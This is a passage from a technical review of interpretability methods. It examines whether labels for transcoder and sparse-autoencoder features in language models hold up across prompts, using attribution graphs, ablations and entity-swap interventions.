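Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a per-layer transcoder's output and the real MLP's output respond to small changes in the input. The responses agreed well for features that copy a neuron and much less for the rest. A feature can therefore help reconstruct the MLP's output on ordinary text without responding to input changes as the MLP does.

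A defender of CLTs can reply that models do repeat information across layers, and that merging the copies is often correct. This argument is strongest for labels that only describe content. For example, "Texas" may be a good label for a feature even if the CLT has connected it to the wrong neighbours. For labels that describe a step in a computation, building the graph with both kinds of transcoder is an easy check, but ablating the model's own components between the two ends of a suspicious edge is a better one.

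### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show how a feature affects where the model attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this missing part for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Their method uses the fact that an attention head's score for a pair of positions, before normalisation, is a product of the two residual-stream vectors. If SAEs write each vector as a sum of features, the score splits into one term per pair of features:

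$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $q$ is the position that attends and $k$ is the position it attends to. The features at $q$ have activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, those at $k$ have activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$, and $W_{QK}$ is fixed for each head. A large term means that its pair of features helped make the head attend from $q$ to $k$.

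Haiku correctly answers B, for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph had a strong edge from the letter B in the list of options to the answer B. That edge is accurate but doesn't show how the model chose B. Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features on option B make the attention heads that carry the letter attend to that option. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer. Someone with only ordinary graphs might see "B" features feeding the output on a hundred such questions and never see the features that determine the choice.

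Kamath and colleagues also found the link that was missing from the antonym graphs. "Opposite" features on the final token steer the heads that turn "small" into "large". When they suppressed these features, the model produced French synonyms of "small" instead.

The most troubling case for recurrence involves two yes-or-no questions, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Much the same kinds of features on "banana" feed a "plausible properties" feature in the first case and a "discordant statements" feature in the second. Different attention heads carry the information, with one set attending when the colour fits the fruit and the other when it doesn't. If an annotator saw only graphs for true statements, the "banana" features would always lead towards "yes", and the annotator could reasonably label them as evidence that the statement is true. More true statements would keep confirming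 this label, and although a false one would refute it, the ordinary graph still wouldn't explain why the label was wrong.

To find features like these, one can ablate a feature twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change. A large difference between the results means the feature works partly through attention, so a label based on its edges is incomplete. Many labels still don't depend on why information moved. For example, "Sally" is a fine label for a feature that carries the name from one "Aunt" to the next, regardless of why the model attended there.

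The added detail explains the score for each position, but it doesn't automatically explain why one position scored higher than the others. Kamath and colleagues also label each head by what it does on the prompt under study, and generally don't expect that to be its only role. Those labels would need testing on other prompts, just as feature labels do.

### Prompts from one template

Some features recur because of the form of the prompt. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to give ratings from 1 to 5, for example of how grammatical a sentence is. In Gemma-3-12B, most of the top transcoder features near the end of the prompt were active on every prompt. These features signal that a number comes next. One of them, at layer 25, is active on the first digits of dates, percentages and quantities in many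 kinds of text. Ranked by recurrence, it would be among the best candidates for a "judge the sentence" label, but it seems to play no part in the judging.

Several groups have measured how much researchers' findings depend on the exact prompts, mostly by repeating the search for a circuit (the part of a model that carries out a task) and calculating the Jaccard overlap between the results. *CircuitSteer* (2026) did this for circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Its circuits, like those of Feldhus and colleagues, consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers.

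| Source | Units | What changed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CircuitSteer* | SAE features | Random draw of examples | 0.86 (toxicity), 0.62 (sycophancy) |
| *CircuitSteer* | Edges between SAE features | Random draw of examples | 0.77 (toxicity), 0.58 (sycophancy) |
| Méloux and colleagues | Edges between components | Prompts redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.56 |
| Méloux and colleagues | Edges between components | New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 |
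| Méloux and colleagues | Edges between components | Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Edges between components | Two separate halves of the prompts | 0.22 to 0.78, depending on model and task |

When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instruction, the circuit changed only about as much as it did between two halves of the original prompts. Renaming the field labels, which a template holds constant, reduced the similarity between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. One such change was from "Sentence:" to "Input:".

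Méloux and colleagues found, oddly, that redrawing from the same prompts disturbed the circuits more than paraphrasing the prompts did. They suggest that the general mechanism is robust to changes of wording while individual edges are noisy. The averages also cover different tasks, because they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts.

The component-level numbers don't transfer directly to features. A transcoder can have tens of thousands of features for one MLP layer, so the layer could take part in every circuit with different features each time. The feature-level results are closer to the evidence needed to show recurrence, but they come from only two draws of examples.

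Circuits that overlap little can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but each worked on the others' prompts, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. If features behave similarly, which Makou and colleagues didn't test, a feature's absence from one graph is only weak evidence against its label, because another feature may have played the same role.

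Two changes to the prompts are more informative about why a feature recurs than another batch of paraphrases. The first keeps the concept but replaces the template, for example by asking for a verdict in words. The second keeps the template but removes the concept, by asking how many words the sentence has, with the answer on the same scale. A feature for judging grammar should still appear after the first change but not the second, while the layer-25 number feature should appear only after the second.

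### Choosing the meaning that suits the prompt

Suppose a feature responds to several unrelated things. Someone reading a graph looks through the passages that activate the feature most strongly, notices the meaning that fits the prompt, and puts the feature into a supernode with that label. They do the same on the next prompt, perhaps influenced by the first label. The feature now counts as recurring in that role, although the reader chose the role both times.

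The chance of finding a fit by accident grows with the number of meanings on offer. If each of five unrelated meanings has a 10% chance of seeming to suit a given prompt, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

An accommodating reader could therefore confirm such a feature on four prompts in ten when it has nothing to do with the task.

Feldhus and colleagues found features that could easily be mislabelled in this way. Two features in layers 25 and 26 of Gemma-3-12B respond to numbers in dates, counts and lists in ordinary text, but they could be labelled "low rating" because they tended to be active when the model gave a low rating. Another, at layer 47, was among the top features for ungrammatical sentences but not for grammatical ones, and elsewhere it is active on the numbers 1 to 3. On these prompts, the labels "bad grammar" and "a small number comes next" predict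 the same activity, because ungrammatical sentences get small numbers. Reversing the scale, so that 1 is the best rating, would make the two predictions differ.

Goodfire describes a feature that promotes even numbers when the first year in the prompt is odd. In the passages that activate it most strongly, which have nothing to do with arithmetic, it is active on "and" in "pros and cons" and on "or" in "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one instance. That may be right, and it would be a remarkable abstraction, but a person trying to reconcile two unrelated meanings would also arrive at this kind of label. The researchers picked this feature by hand, as one of the clear or interesting ones, from a graph for a single prompt.

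A feature may be much less active in a graph than in its top passages, so those passages can hide its other meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well one can recognise what activates a unit, first from its strongest activations and then from its whole range. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations but noticeably worse on the whole range. This favours transcoder features, but it compares averages and doesn't rule out other meanings for any particular feature.

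A supernode's label can reasonably leave out some of a feature's meanings. A feature with three meanings may contribute only one of them on a given prompt, and naming that one describes the graph accurately. Ameisen and colleagues' "digital" features, for example, mattered only for the word's initial letter. The reasoning becomes circular when researchers apply the label to other prompts and count each new success as evidence about the feature.

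Fixing a feature's label before looking at new prompts avoids circular reasoning, because the label can't be revised to fit them. A researcher can also test how easily a reader finds a fit by secretly replacing some features in a graph with random ones from the same layer. The share of replacements that the reader still gives a suitable role estimates the rate of false confirmations. The same test works when a language model annotates the graphs.

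### Errors that more graphs reduce

More graphs help with errors that differ from prompt to prompt, such as when a feature barely passes the pruning threshold once or matches the task by coincidence. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of individual edges in GPT-2 Small on single inputs and found a standard deviation of about half the mean. Averaging over 25 independent prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about a tenth of the mean. In vision models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew.

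If $\sigma$ is the size of the error that varies independently between graphs and $b$ the error that all of them share, the expected squared error of an average over $n$ graphs is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks. A dictionary's mistakes, a CLT's shortcuts and the missing effects on attention all belong mainly to $b$. New kinds of prompts may reveal a problem with the dictionary, but they can't fix it. For instance, the replacement model may give different answers from the original on those prompts.

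Template effects can fall under either term. Substituting another fifty states into the same sentence leaves these effects in $b$, while asking the question in fifty different ways moves much of the error into $\sigma$, where averaging reduces it. Whether more graphs help detect circular labelling depends on the reader. Each new graph can contradict a label fixed in advance, but if the reader adjusts the label's meaning every time, a thousand graphs will agree with it about as well as ten did.

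## Testing labelled features by swapping one entity for another

Further graphs from the same dictionary tend to repeat the dictionary's mistakes. Intervening on the original model can reveal these mistakes, but only if the intervention should have a different effect when the label is wrong. Suppressing the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt should make "Austin" less likely, but suppressing almost any influential feature might do the same. Replacing them with "California" features is a better test because it should make the model answer "Sacramento", and few other features would have that effect.

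### Perturbation tests on Anthropic's models

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs mostly by suppression. They reversed the sign of every feature's activation in a supernode, so 5 became −5. Then they measured how much activation remained in the other supernodes and how the next-token probabilities changed, and compared both with the graph's predictions.

Constrained patching works on a range of layers. It calculates in advance what the MLP layers in that range would output with the altered features, holds them to those values, and lets the model run normally after the range. Attention patterns stay as they were in the original run. Nothing inside the range can react to the change, so the test is how it affects later layers. If a graph shows feature A exciting feature B and B exciting feature C, for example, suppressing A should also weaken C.

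The results mostly agreed with the graphs. On the acronym prompt, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, suppressing either "Michael Jordan" or "sport" made "basketball" much less likely but affected the other supernode less, as expected of two parallel paths.

The results for addition were less consistent. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in "36+59", Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The researchers advise treating such explanations of the numbers with skepticism.

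They also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. For each pair of features, they compared the earlier one's influence on the later one in the graph with how much ablating the earlier one changed the later one's activation. The rank correlation was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted how much ablating it would change the next-token probabilities, better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. Features that survive pruning therefore tend to matter in the original model.

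Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in the original model and in the replacement model that the graph describes. One layer later, the resulting changes were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies then grew from layer to layer. The team calls its validation "very coarse", partly because it usually picks the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

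These numbers support the graphs more than the labels. The correlation of 0.72 is calculated without the labels, so shuffling them wouldn't change it. It also ignores sign, so it can't show whether one feature raised or lowered another. The supernode experiments depend on the labels, but they mainly test the prediction that suppressing a group will make some answer less likely.

### From Texas to California

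Lindsey and colleagues ran a test in which the label predicts the new answer. They built a second graph, for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Oakland, and identified its "California" features. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento". A group of features that meant only "say a city" couldn't have singled out Sacramento. Swapping in a place other than a US state required stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for such places fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

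A few successful swaps can't show how often labels are right. Birardi and Paulo automated the test for their four kinds of question in Gemma-2-2B and released data from 44,596 interventions. Each question has an input, an intermediate and an answer field, which for the states are the city, the state and the capital. In one example, they try to turn a question about Fort Wayne, Indiana, into one about Minnesota:

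1. They build a graph for each state's prompt and sort its features into named supernodes, using their rules for activity on probe prompts.
2. They choose which fields to swap, here the state and the capital, and collect the matching supernodes from both graphs.
3. While the model processes the Fort Wayne prompt, they scale the contributions of the Indiana features by −2 and those of the Minnesota features by 20.
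4. The model continues the text for about ten tokens, with attention free to change.
5. They count a hit if the target's answer appears in the continuation.

Here the model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St Paul". A successful swap is stronger evidence than a success in the perturbation tests above, because attention can change during the swap. The graphs assume frozen attention, so their predictions could fail when it changes.

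The scoring is lenient. An output counts as a hit if it gives the full answer, starts with a token that is part of the answer, or includes any content word of the answer with at least three letters. Birardi and Paulo chose this rule after reading outputs that a stricter rule had counted as misses and finding that most of them named the target. But the lenient rule also counts some weak cases as hits. They describe a swap from Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* to Monet's *Water Lilies* as a hit in name only, because "Claude" barely reached a probability of 6% and "Georges" still dominated. They score the controls by the same rule, so leniency alone can't explain a large gap between the labelled features and the controls.

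### Results and controls

Adding hundreds of large vectors to a model's activations will change its output whatever the vectors mean. Birardi and Paulo therefore compare the labelled features with two controls:

- **Random features.** They draw the same number of features from the same layers, but from outside every supernode that matches a concept in the domain. They do this three times for each pair.
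- **Influential features.** They rank the features in each graph by influence and take them from the top until their total influence matches that of the labelled features.

The table gives the percentage of pairs with a hit. "Default" means swapping all three fields at the strengths above. "Best" means a pair counts if any of the seven combinations of fields produced a hit, either at the default strength or after a search over other strengths. For the random control, "Best" means the best of the three draws with the same search.

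| Domain | Pairs | Labelled, default | Random, default | Labelled, best | Random, best | Influential, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 31.4 | 4.6 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 90 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 132 | 23.5 | 0.5 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The two random figures for the states can't both be right under one scoring rule. If each random draw succeeds on 4.6% of pairs, the best of three draws must succeed on at least 4.6%, but the reported figure is 0.7%. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, because even if the three draws never succeeded on the same pair, they would reach 13.8% at the default strength, far below 72.8%.

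The influential control covers fewer pairs in two domains. On the 56 painting pairs it covers, the labelled features succeeded 16.1% of the time and the control 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). For products, the reported counts are consistent only if the comparison covers 90 pairs instead of 132. On those 90, the labelled features succeeded 50.0% of the time and the control 1.1%.

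For states, books and products, features chosen by label redirect the model much more often than either control does. The evidence for paintings is weak. Birardi and Paulo point out that a painter's first name, such as "Claude", has many associations outside painting, and that the painting graphs have the highest share of error nodes, 17%.

### How much the best settings flatter the labels

Choosing the fields separately for each pair accounts for almost all of the gap between 31.4% and 72.8%. That choice alone raises the success rate for the states to 69.8%, and the search over strengths adds three points. But the fields are chosen using the outcome of the test, so someone with a new pair of states wouldn't know in advance which of the seven combinations would work.

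Using the same combination of fields and strength for every pair gives a fairer estimate. Swapping only the intermediate and answer fields, at the default strength, succeeds on 43.6% of pairs for states, 66.7% for books, 34.1% for products and 1.1% for paintings. These rates are still slightly inflated, because Birardi and Paulo used the same pairs to find that this combination tends to work best.

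Leaving out the input field helps most for books, where including the character's features lowers the success rate from 66.7% to about 6%. Birardi and Paulo attribute this to input features encoding what the model reads, whereas the other two fields encode what it should produce. The label "Katniss Everdeen" may still correctly describe what activates a feature, even if amplifying that feature is a poor way to make the model name the author who created her.

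Swapping a single field gives the best evidence here for an intermediate step. Swapping only the book's features produced the new author in 63.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for swapping only the author's features. A label such as "The Hunger Games" doesn't contain "Suzanne Collins", so the model has to infer the author from the book. Swapping only the state's features produced the new capital in 24.1% of cases.

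The number of pairs also overstates the amount of evidence, because the 2,450 state pairs reuse the groups for 50 states and the 90 book pairs reuse those for ten characters. Success depends heavily on the target, and Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely work, whatever the source. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the model already gives their capitals a low probability, in which case these failures are more evidence about the model's knowledge than about the labels.

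The random features match the labelled ones in number and layer but not in influence. The influential features match them in total influence but are fewer, because each has more influence. There was also a choice among seven combinations of fields for the labelled features, but not for either control. That choice can't account for the whole gap, since the fixed combination still reaches 43.6% for states, against 4.2% for the influential features. A set of unlabelled features matched in number, layer and influence would be a better control.

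### Why redirection is better evidence than suppression

In many swaps the old answer disappears and the new one never arrives. Counting the disappearance as a success would make the labels look much better, especially for the states, but it would do the same for random features. These are the percentages of swaps, at the default settings, in which the source's answer was suppressed:

| Domain | Labelled features | Random features |
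|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8 | 83.4 |
| Books | 64.4 | 88.1 |
| Products | 64.4 | 87.4 |
| Paintings | 37.8 | 74.4 |

Intervening on random features suppresses the old answer 74–88% of the time and, outside the states, does so more reliably than intervening on the labelled ones. Enough disruption anywhere in the model will suppress a specific answer, but producing a specific new one requires raising it above every alternative in the vocabulary.

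As in the "say a capital" example, the strength of evidence for a label depends on how much more probable the evidence is under that label than under a rival. If random features stand in for a wrong label, suppression in the states domain is only about 1.1 times as likely under the right label (92.8/83.4), so it is almost worthless as evidence. Redirection is nearly seven times as likely (31.4/4.6). In the other three domains, suppression is more likely with random features than with labelled ones.

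Comparison with random features is a weak test, though, because nobody seriously proposes that the "California" group means nothing in particular. It is more useful to test the label against similar ones, such as "the western United States" or "large Californian cities". Redirection provides some evidence about these too, because a group that stood for the western states in general would not favour Sacramento over Salt Lake City. But a group that stood for "Sacramento and whatever people mention alongside it" could still pass.

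The same reasoning applies to the test in which Patel and colleagues doubled the group for the intermediate state. Doubling it raised the probability of an answer the prompt already supported, whereas a swap is meant to produce one that nothing in the prompt supports.

### Automatic and human groups on the Dallas prompt

Only the Dallas graph has a public human annotation, so Birardi and Paulo used it to compare ways of choosing the features to amplify. In each trial, they started from a prompt about one of the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin". They always suppressed the automatically grouped features for the source state, and varied only which features they amplified for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

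| Features amplified | States redirected to "Austin" | Success per intervention | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 30.1% | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 26.2% | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential | 6 of 49 | 12.2% | 100 |
| 21 most influential | 3 of 49 | 6.1% | 21 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 0% | 3.4 |

Automatic and human groups do about equally well (40 against 38), but the human groups need fewer features, four on average, and less amplification, typically 2 compared with about 4 for the automatic groups. Many of the features in the automatic groups may therefore contribute little, even though the groups as a whole pass.

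The shuffled version starts from the same features as the human annotation but assigns them to the wrong groups. The labels determine which features each swap amplifies, so shuffling them changes the selection, and no swap succeeds. So it matters which features carry which label. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the shuffled selections also had less than a third of the influence. But low influence doesn't seem to explain the failures, since the 100 most influential features had about twice the influence of the automatic groups and succeeded on only six states.

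The "six of 49" figure also needs a qualification, because the automatic and human groups succeed on a state if any of seven combinations of fields works, whereas the influential features are tested with only one combination. The automatic groups succeed on 82% of states but in 30% of individual interventions, compared with 12% on both measures for the 100 most influential features.

An earlier version of the experiment supports the same conclusion. In that version, Birardi and Paulo gave the influential features their automatic labels and also allowed the seven combinations. The swap succeeded on 63% of states with the top 21 features, 69% with the top 100, and 82% with the top 200, which matched the automatic groups. They discarded this version as unfair because the control was not supposed to use the labels.

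A reading more favourable to the labels is that they may have helped mainly by showing which influential features to leave out, since about 90% of the top 21 features already belonged to the automatic groups. Alternatively, making seven attempts may simply work better than making one. Splitting the influential features into seven random subsets, without using labels, would distinguish these explanations.

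### A Kansas city that wasn't the capital

Failed swaps can show what is wrong with a label. In one swap, Birardi and Paulo started from the question about Burlington, Vermont, suppressed the Vermont features and amplified those from the graph for Wichita, Kansas. A successful swap would have produced "Topeka", but the model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson", naming a smaller Kansas city that neither prompt mentions.

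The features were clearly related to Kansas, but Birardi and Paulo conclude that they seem to encode Kansas cities in general, and that no change of strength fixes the problem. A label that ties them to Topeka would therefore be too narrow. The graph for Wichita couldn't have shown this, and more prompts about the capital of Kansas would have kept confirming the narrow label, because features that promote any city in Kansas would promote the right answer in all of these cases.

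This is only one output, and it has another possible explanation. The intervention might have disrupted the part of the computation that represents the request for a capital, so that the model named some city in the correct state. Amplifying the same features on a question about a state's governor or nickname would help distinguish the two explanations. The answer should still fit Kansas if the features represent the state itself, but shift towards a city if they represent its cities.

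Birardi and Paulo's second measure of success doesn't detect this failure, because it compares the target's score only with the scores of the other possible answers in the domain. For this pair, at the default strength, "Topeka" at its best position led every other state capital by 8.34. Hutchinson isn't a state capital, so it doesn't enter the comparison. A measure restricted to a list of expected answers can't show that a label is wrong when the evidence is an answer outside that list.

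Something similar happened in a swap from Windows to Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets. Amplifying the features labelled as the company should have led the model to name its founder, Palmer Luckey. Instead, the probability of "Rift", the company's headset, rose to about 55%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that these features encode the product's identity. They chose extreme cases like this one deliberately, and describe their explanations as hypotheses about the particular pair.

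### When a group passes and its members don't

A hit shows that a group of features, amplified together, pushes the model towards the answer that the labels predict. It is much weaker evidence about any one feature. In the swaps between technology companies, Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect six other companies' prompts to Facebook using only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential of its 67 features. None of these smaller sets made the model name Mark Zuckerberg at any of four strengths, from 20 upwards, but the full set did. This doesn't show that all 67 labels are right, or even which features the result depended on.

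Some features in a group may contribute nothing to the choice of entity. In a swap between Dallas and Oakland, for example, the 15 features whose labels changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)" could be suppressed under the first label and amplified under the second. If they mean "say a capital", other features must determine which capital the model names. The swap could then succeed even if the label "Say (Sacramento)" was wrong for all 15.

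Ameisen and colleagues found a related problem when they looked for a feature that means "say 'during'". They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and each candidate feature was active on only some of them. A group of features labelled "say 'during'" could therefore pass a test on every prompt even though the label is too broad for each feature in the group. Features also covered fewer contexts in larger dictionaries, so this mismatch may be worse in the dictionaries that reconstruct a model best.

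One could test individual labels by starting from a successful swap, removing one feature at a time and recording the change in the target's score. If removing a feature makes no difference, its label may be wrong, or another feature may have the same effect. Amplifying the removed feature alone might distinguish these cases, but a single feature may be too weak to change the answer even if its label is right.

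The swaps also cover only one model and one kind of task, recalling a fact in two steps. Birardi and Paulo developed their labelling rules on the states and then applied them unchanged to books, products and paintings, so the success with books is a test of the rules on new material. According to Arora and colleagues, manual analyses found very similar two-step circuits for state capitals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in another Anthropic model and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But this doesn't show that the same rules would produce usable labels in those models, or on antonyms, code or dialogue. When Birardi and Paulo tried a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", the rules produced incoherent results until they added a list of French function words.

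## How often a feature's effect changes with context or strength

Nobody seems to have measured how often a single recurring feature keeps its effect in other kinds of prompts. Entity swaps don't measure this, because they test groups of features on the kind of question the features came from. A direct test would choose features because they recur in attribution graphs, intervene on each one in other kinds of prompts, and count how many behave as labelled. The nearest figures come mostly from SAE features, which researchers chose by how often they were active, and not from transcoder features in graphs.

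Lee and colleagues recount that work from 2024 found that the same steering could succeed on one input and fail on another, and that a feature for refusing requests, identified on chat data, didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Several studies from 2026 allow a rough estimate of how common such variation is.

### Recurring features from attribution graphs

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing study in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. They studied a chatbot memory system in which a language model extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether to add, change or delete a stored fact, and later answers questions from the store. For each operation, they built 200 attribution graphs with per-layer transcoders, in Qwen-3 models of four sizes, and ranked features by how many graphs they appeared in.

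They then ablated the ten most recurrent features together on the 30% of prompts they had set aside. The table shows how much more this changed the probability of the model's top prediction than ablating random active features from the same layers did.

| Model | Extracting facts | Deciding what to store | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
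| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

Features recurred in all twelve cases, but in two of them, both in the smallest model, ablating the ten most recurrent had no detectable effect. In that model, the recurring features for answering were active only on formatting tokens. So even the most recurrent features in a set of graphs can contribute almost nothing that ablation detects, perhaps because many other features contribute to the same behavior.

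In the other ten cases, the recurring features also mattered on new prompts. But these prompts used the same template, and each measured effect was the combined effect of ten features, so the results don't show how many of those features would keep their role with a different template.

### Removing one feature in up to 64 contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested features one at a time. They used SAEs for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For a given feature and prompt, they

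1. replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it, and recorded the logits;
2. did the same with the feature's contribution missing from the reconstruction;
3. subtracted the first set of logits from the second.

This gives a vector with one number per vocabulary token. Both runs start from the reconstruction, so the difference between them comes from the feature, not from the SAE's errors. They repeated this on up to 64 prompts where the feature was active, and drew no conclusion about features with fewer than eight usable prompts.

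What the ablation takes out at layer 12 always lies along the feature's decoder vector, but the later layers can turn that same change into something different on each prompt. To measure how different, Hoang and colleagues scaled the $n$ vectors to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If all the effects point the same way, $C$ is 1. A feature counts as having one consistent direction if $C$ is at least 0.80.

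Suppose that removing a feature changes only the scores of "Paris" and "Rome". It lowers them by 2 and 0 on one prompt, by 4 and 3 on another, and by 0 and 1 on a third. Scaled to length 1, the effects are (−1, 0), (−0.8, −0.6) and (0, −1). The three pairwise cosines are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, so $C$ is 0.47 and the feature fails. If the third prompt had given the same result as the second, the cosines would have been 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so $C$ would have been 0.87 and the feature would have passed.

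Features that fail can still show a looser pattern, such as effects that point in either direction along one line or stay within a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues call effects diffuse if they spread over many dimensions, and undefined if they fit none of the paper's descriptions.

$C$ is a strict test of a label because it measures the effect on the whole vocabulary. For example, removing a feature might always lower "Austin" by 1 but also cause unrelated changes of total length 2, in a new direction each time. The label "say Austin" would be right on every prompt, but $C$ would be only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. For $C$ to reach 0.80, the constant part of the effect must be at least twice as long as the part that varies.

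### Recurring features with no fixed effect

To find recurring features, Hoang and colleagues used four tasks that the model can solve only by following the prompt:

- copying the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt;
- giving the answer that the prompt has assigned to certain trigger words;
- completing rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin";
- translating a word after seeing some examples.

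Each task had 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families. A feature qualified if it was active at the final token on at least 90% of all prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. These criteria gave 239 selections over the four tasks and three types of SAE. Some features count more than once because they qualified for several tasks. In the TopK SAE, for example, four of the five features selected for copying were also among the nine selected for trigger words.

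For comparison, they examined factual features, which are connected with the country a city is in. An optimisation procedure had picked them because swapping them changes the country without changing other facts about the city. The table includes only factual features with enough usable prompts.

| Effects across prompts | Recurring, all SAEs | Factual, ReLU SAE | Factual, TopK SAE | Factual, Matryoshka SAE |
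|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| A looser pattern | 3 | 1,090 | 435 | 533 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Only 3 of the 239 recurring selections, about 1%, had one consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions about the shape of effects to the large undefined group, which could include features that scored 0.75 as well as features that scored 0.

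Recurrence doesn't seem to make the effects vary, since consistent directions are just as rare among the factual features (25 of 10,632). However, there is no group of less recurrent features from the same tasks to compare with. The factual group is also very mixed. In the ReLU SAE, the procedure originally picked 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and so many are unlikely to have much to do with countries.

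The recurring features nevertheless had a large effect on the model's answers. Hoang and colleagues ablated all the recurring features for a task at once, on prompts that the model had answered correctly. They also ablated 20 random sets of features, matched to the recurring set in size and in how often and how strongly the features were active. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the model still answered correctly, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

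| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Trigger words | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Invented categories | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translation | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

The clearest case is the trigger-word task in the TopK SAE, where ablating nine recurring features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched controls cut it only to 93.6%. None of the nine features had an effect in one consistent direction. Recurrence was therefore associated with causal importance, at least for the set, but not with a fixed effect. It is unknown which of the nine contributed most to the drop in accuracy.

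### Must a copying feature have a fixed direction?

A feature's effect can change with context even if the feature always contributes to the same operation. If a feature helps the model copy a word, removing it should make "apple" less likely when the word to copy is "apple", and "car" less likely when it is "car". Hoang and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, distinguishing features tied to values, such as a particular country, from features tied to operations, such as copying, whose effect on the output depends on the prompt.

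In the extreme case, removing the feature lowers only the copied word's score. The effects on any two prompts with different copied words then have a cosine of 0, so with 64 different words $C$ is 0 even though the feature's role never changes. A low $C$ is therefore evidence against a label like "say apple", but not against "copy the earlier word".

The drop in accuracy fits this reply, because ablation made the model answer most trigger-word prompts incorrectly, whatever the right answer was. But the support is weak, because the accuracy figures don't show whether only the right answer's score fell or the whole computation broke down.

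Factual features are a bigger problem for the reply. A feature for "France" has no word to copy from the prompt, so it should push the output the same way each time, but hardly any factual features do. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing such a feature might make a rival country more likely under one phrasing and change associations with languages under another. If so, the effects of copying features probably also vary with phrasing, and changes in the copied word would explain only part of the variation.

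Four comparisons would help to separate a varying direction from a varying role:

- **The answer's own score.** For each prompt, measure how far the right answer falls relative to the other words in the prompt. If the feature's role is to help copy, the answer should nearly always fall.
- **Same word, different surroundings.** $C$ should rise sharply if the copied word is the main reason why directions differ.
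- **Different word, same surroundings.** The drop should move from "apple" to "car".
- **No copying.** On prompts whose next word doesn't depend on copying, the effect should be small.

Hoang and colleagues don't report any of these. They could probably start with their existing prompts. Each family in the copying task has its own sequence and target word, so effects should agree much better within families than between them.

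### Twenty-two recurring features and one translation switch

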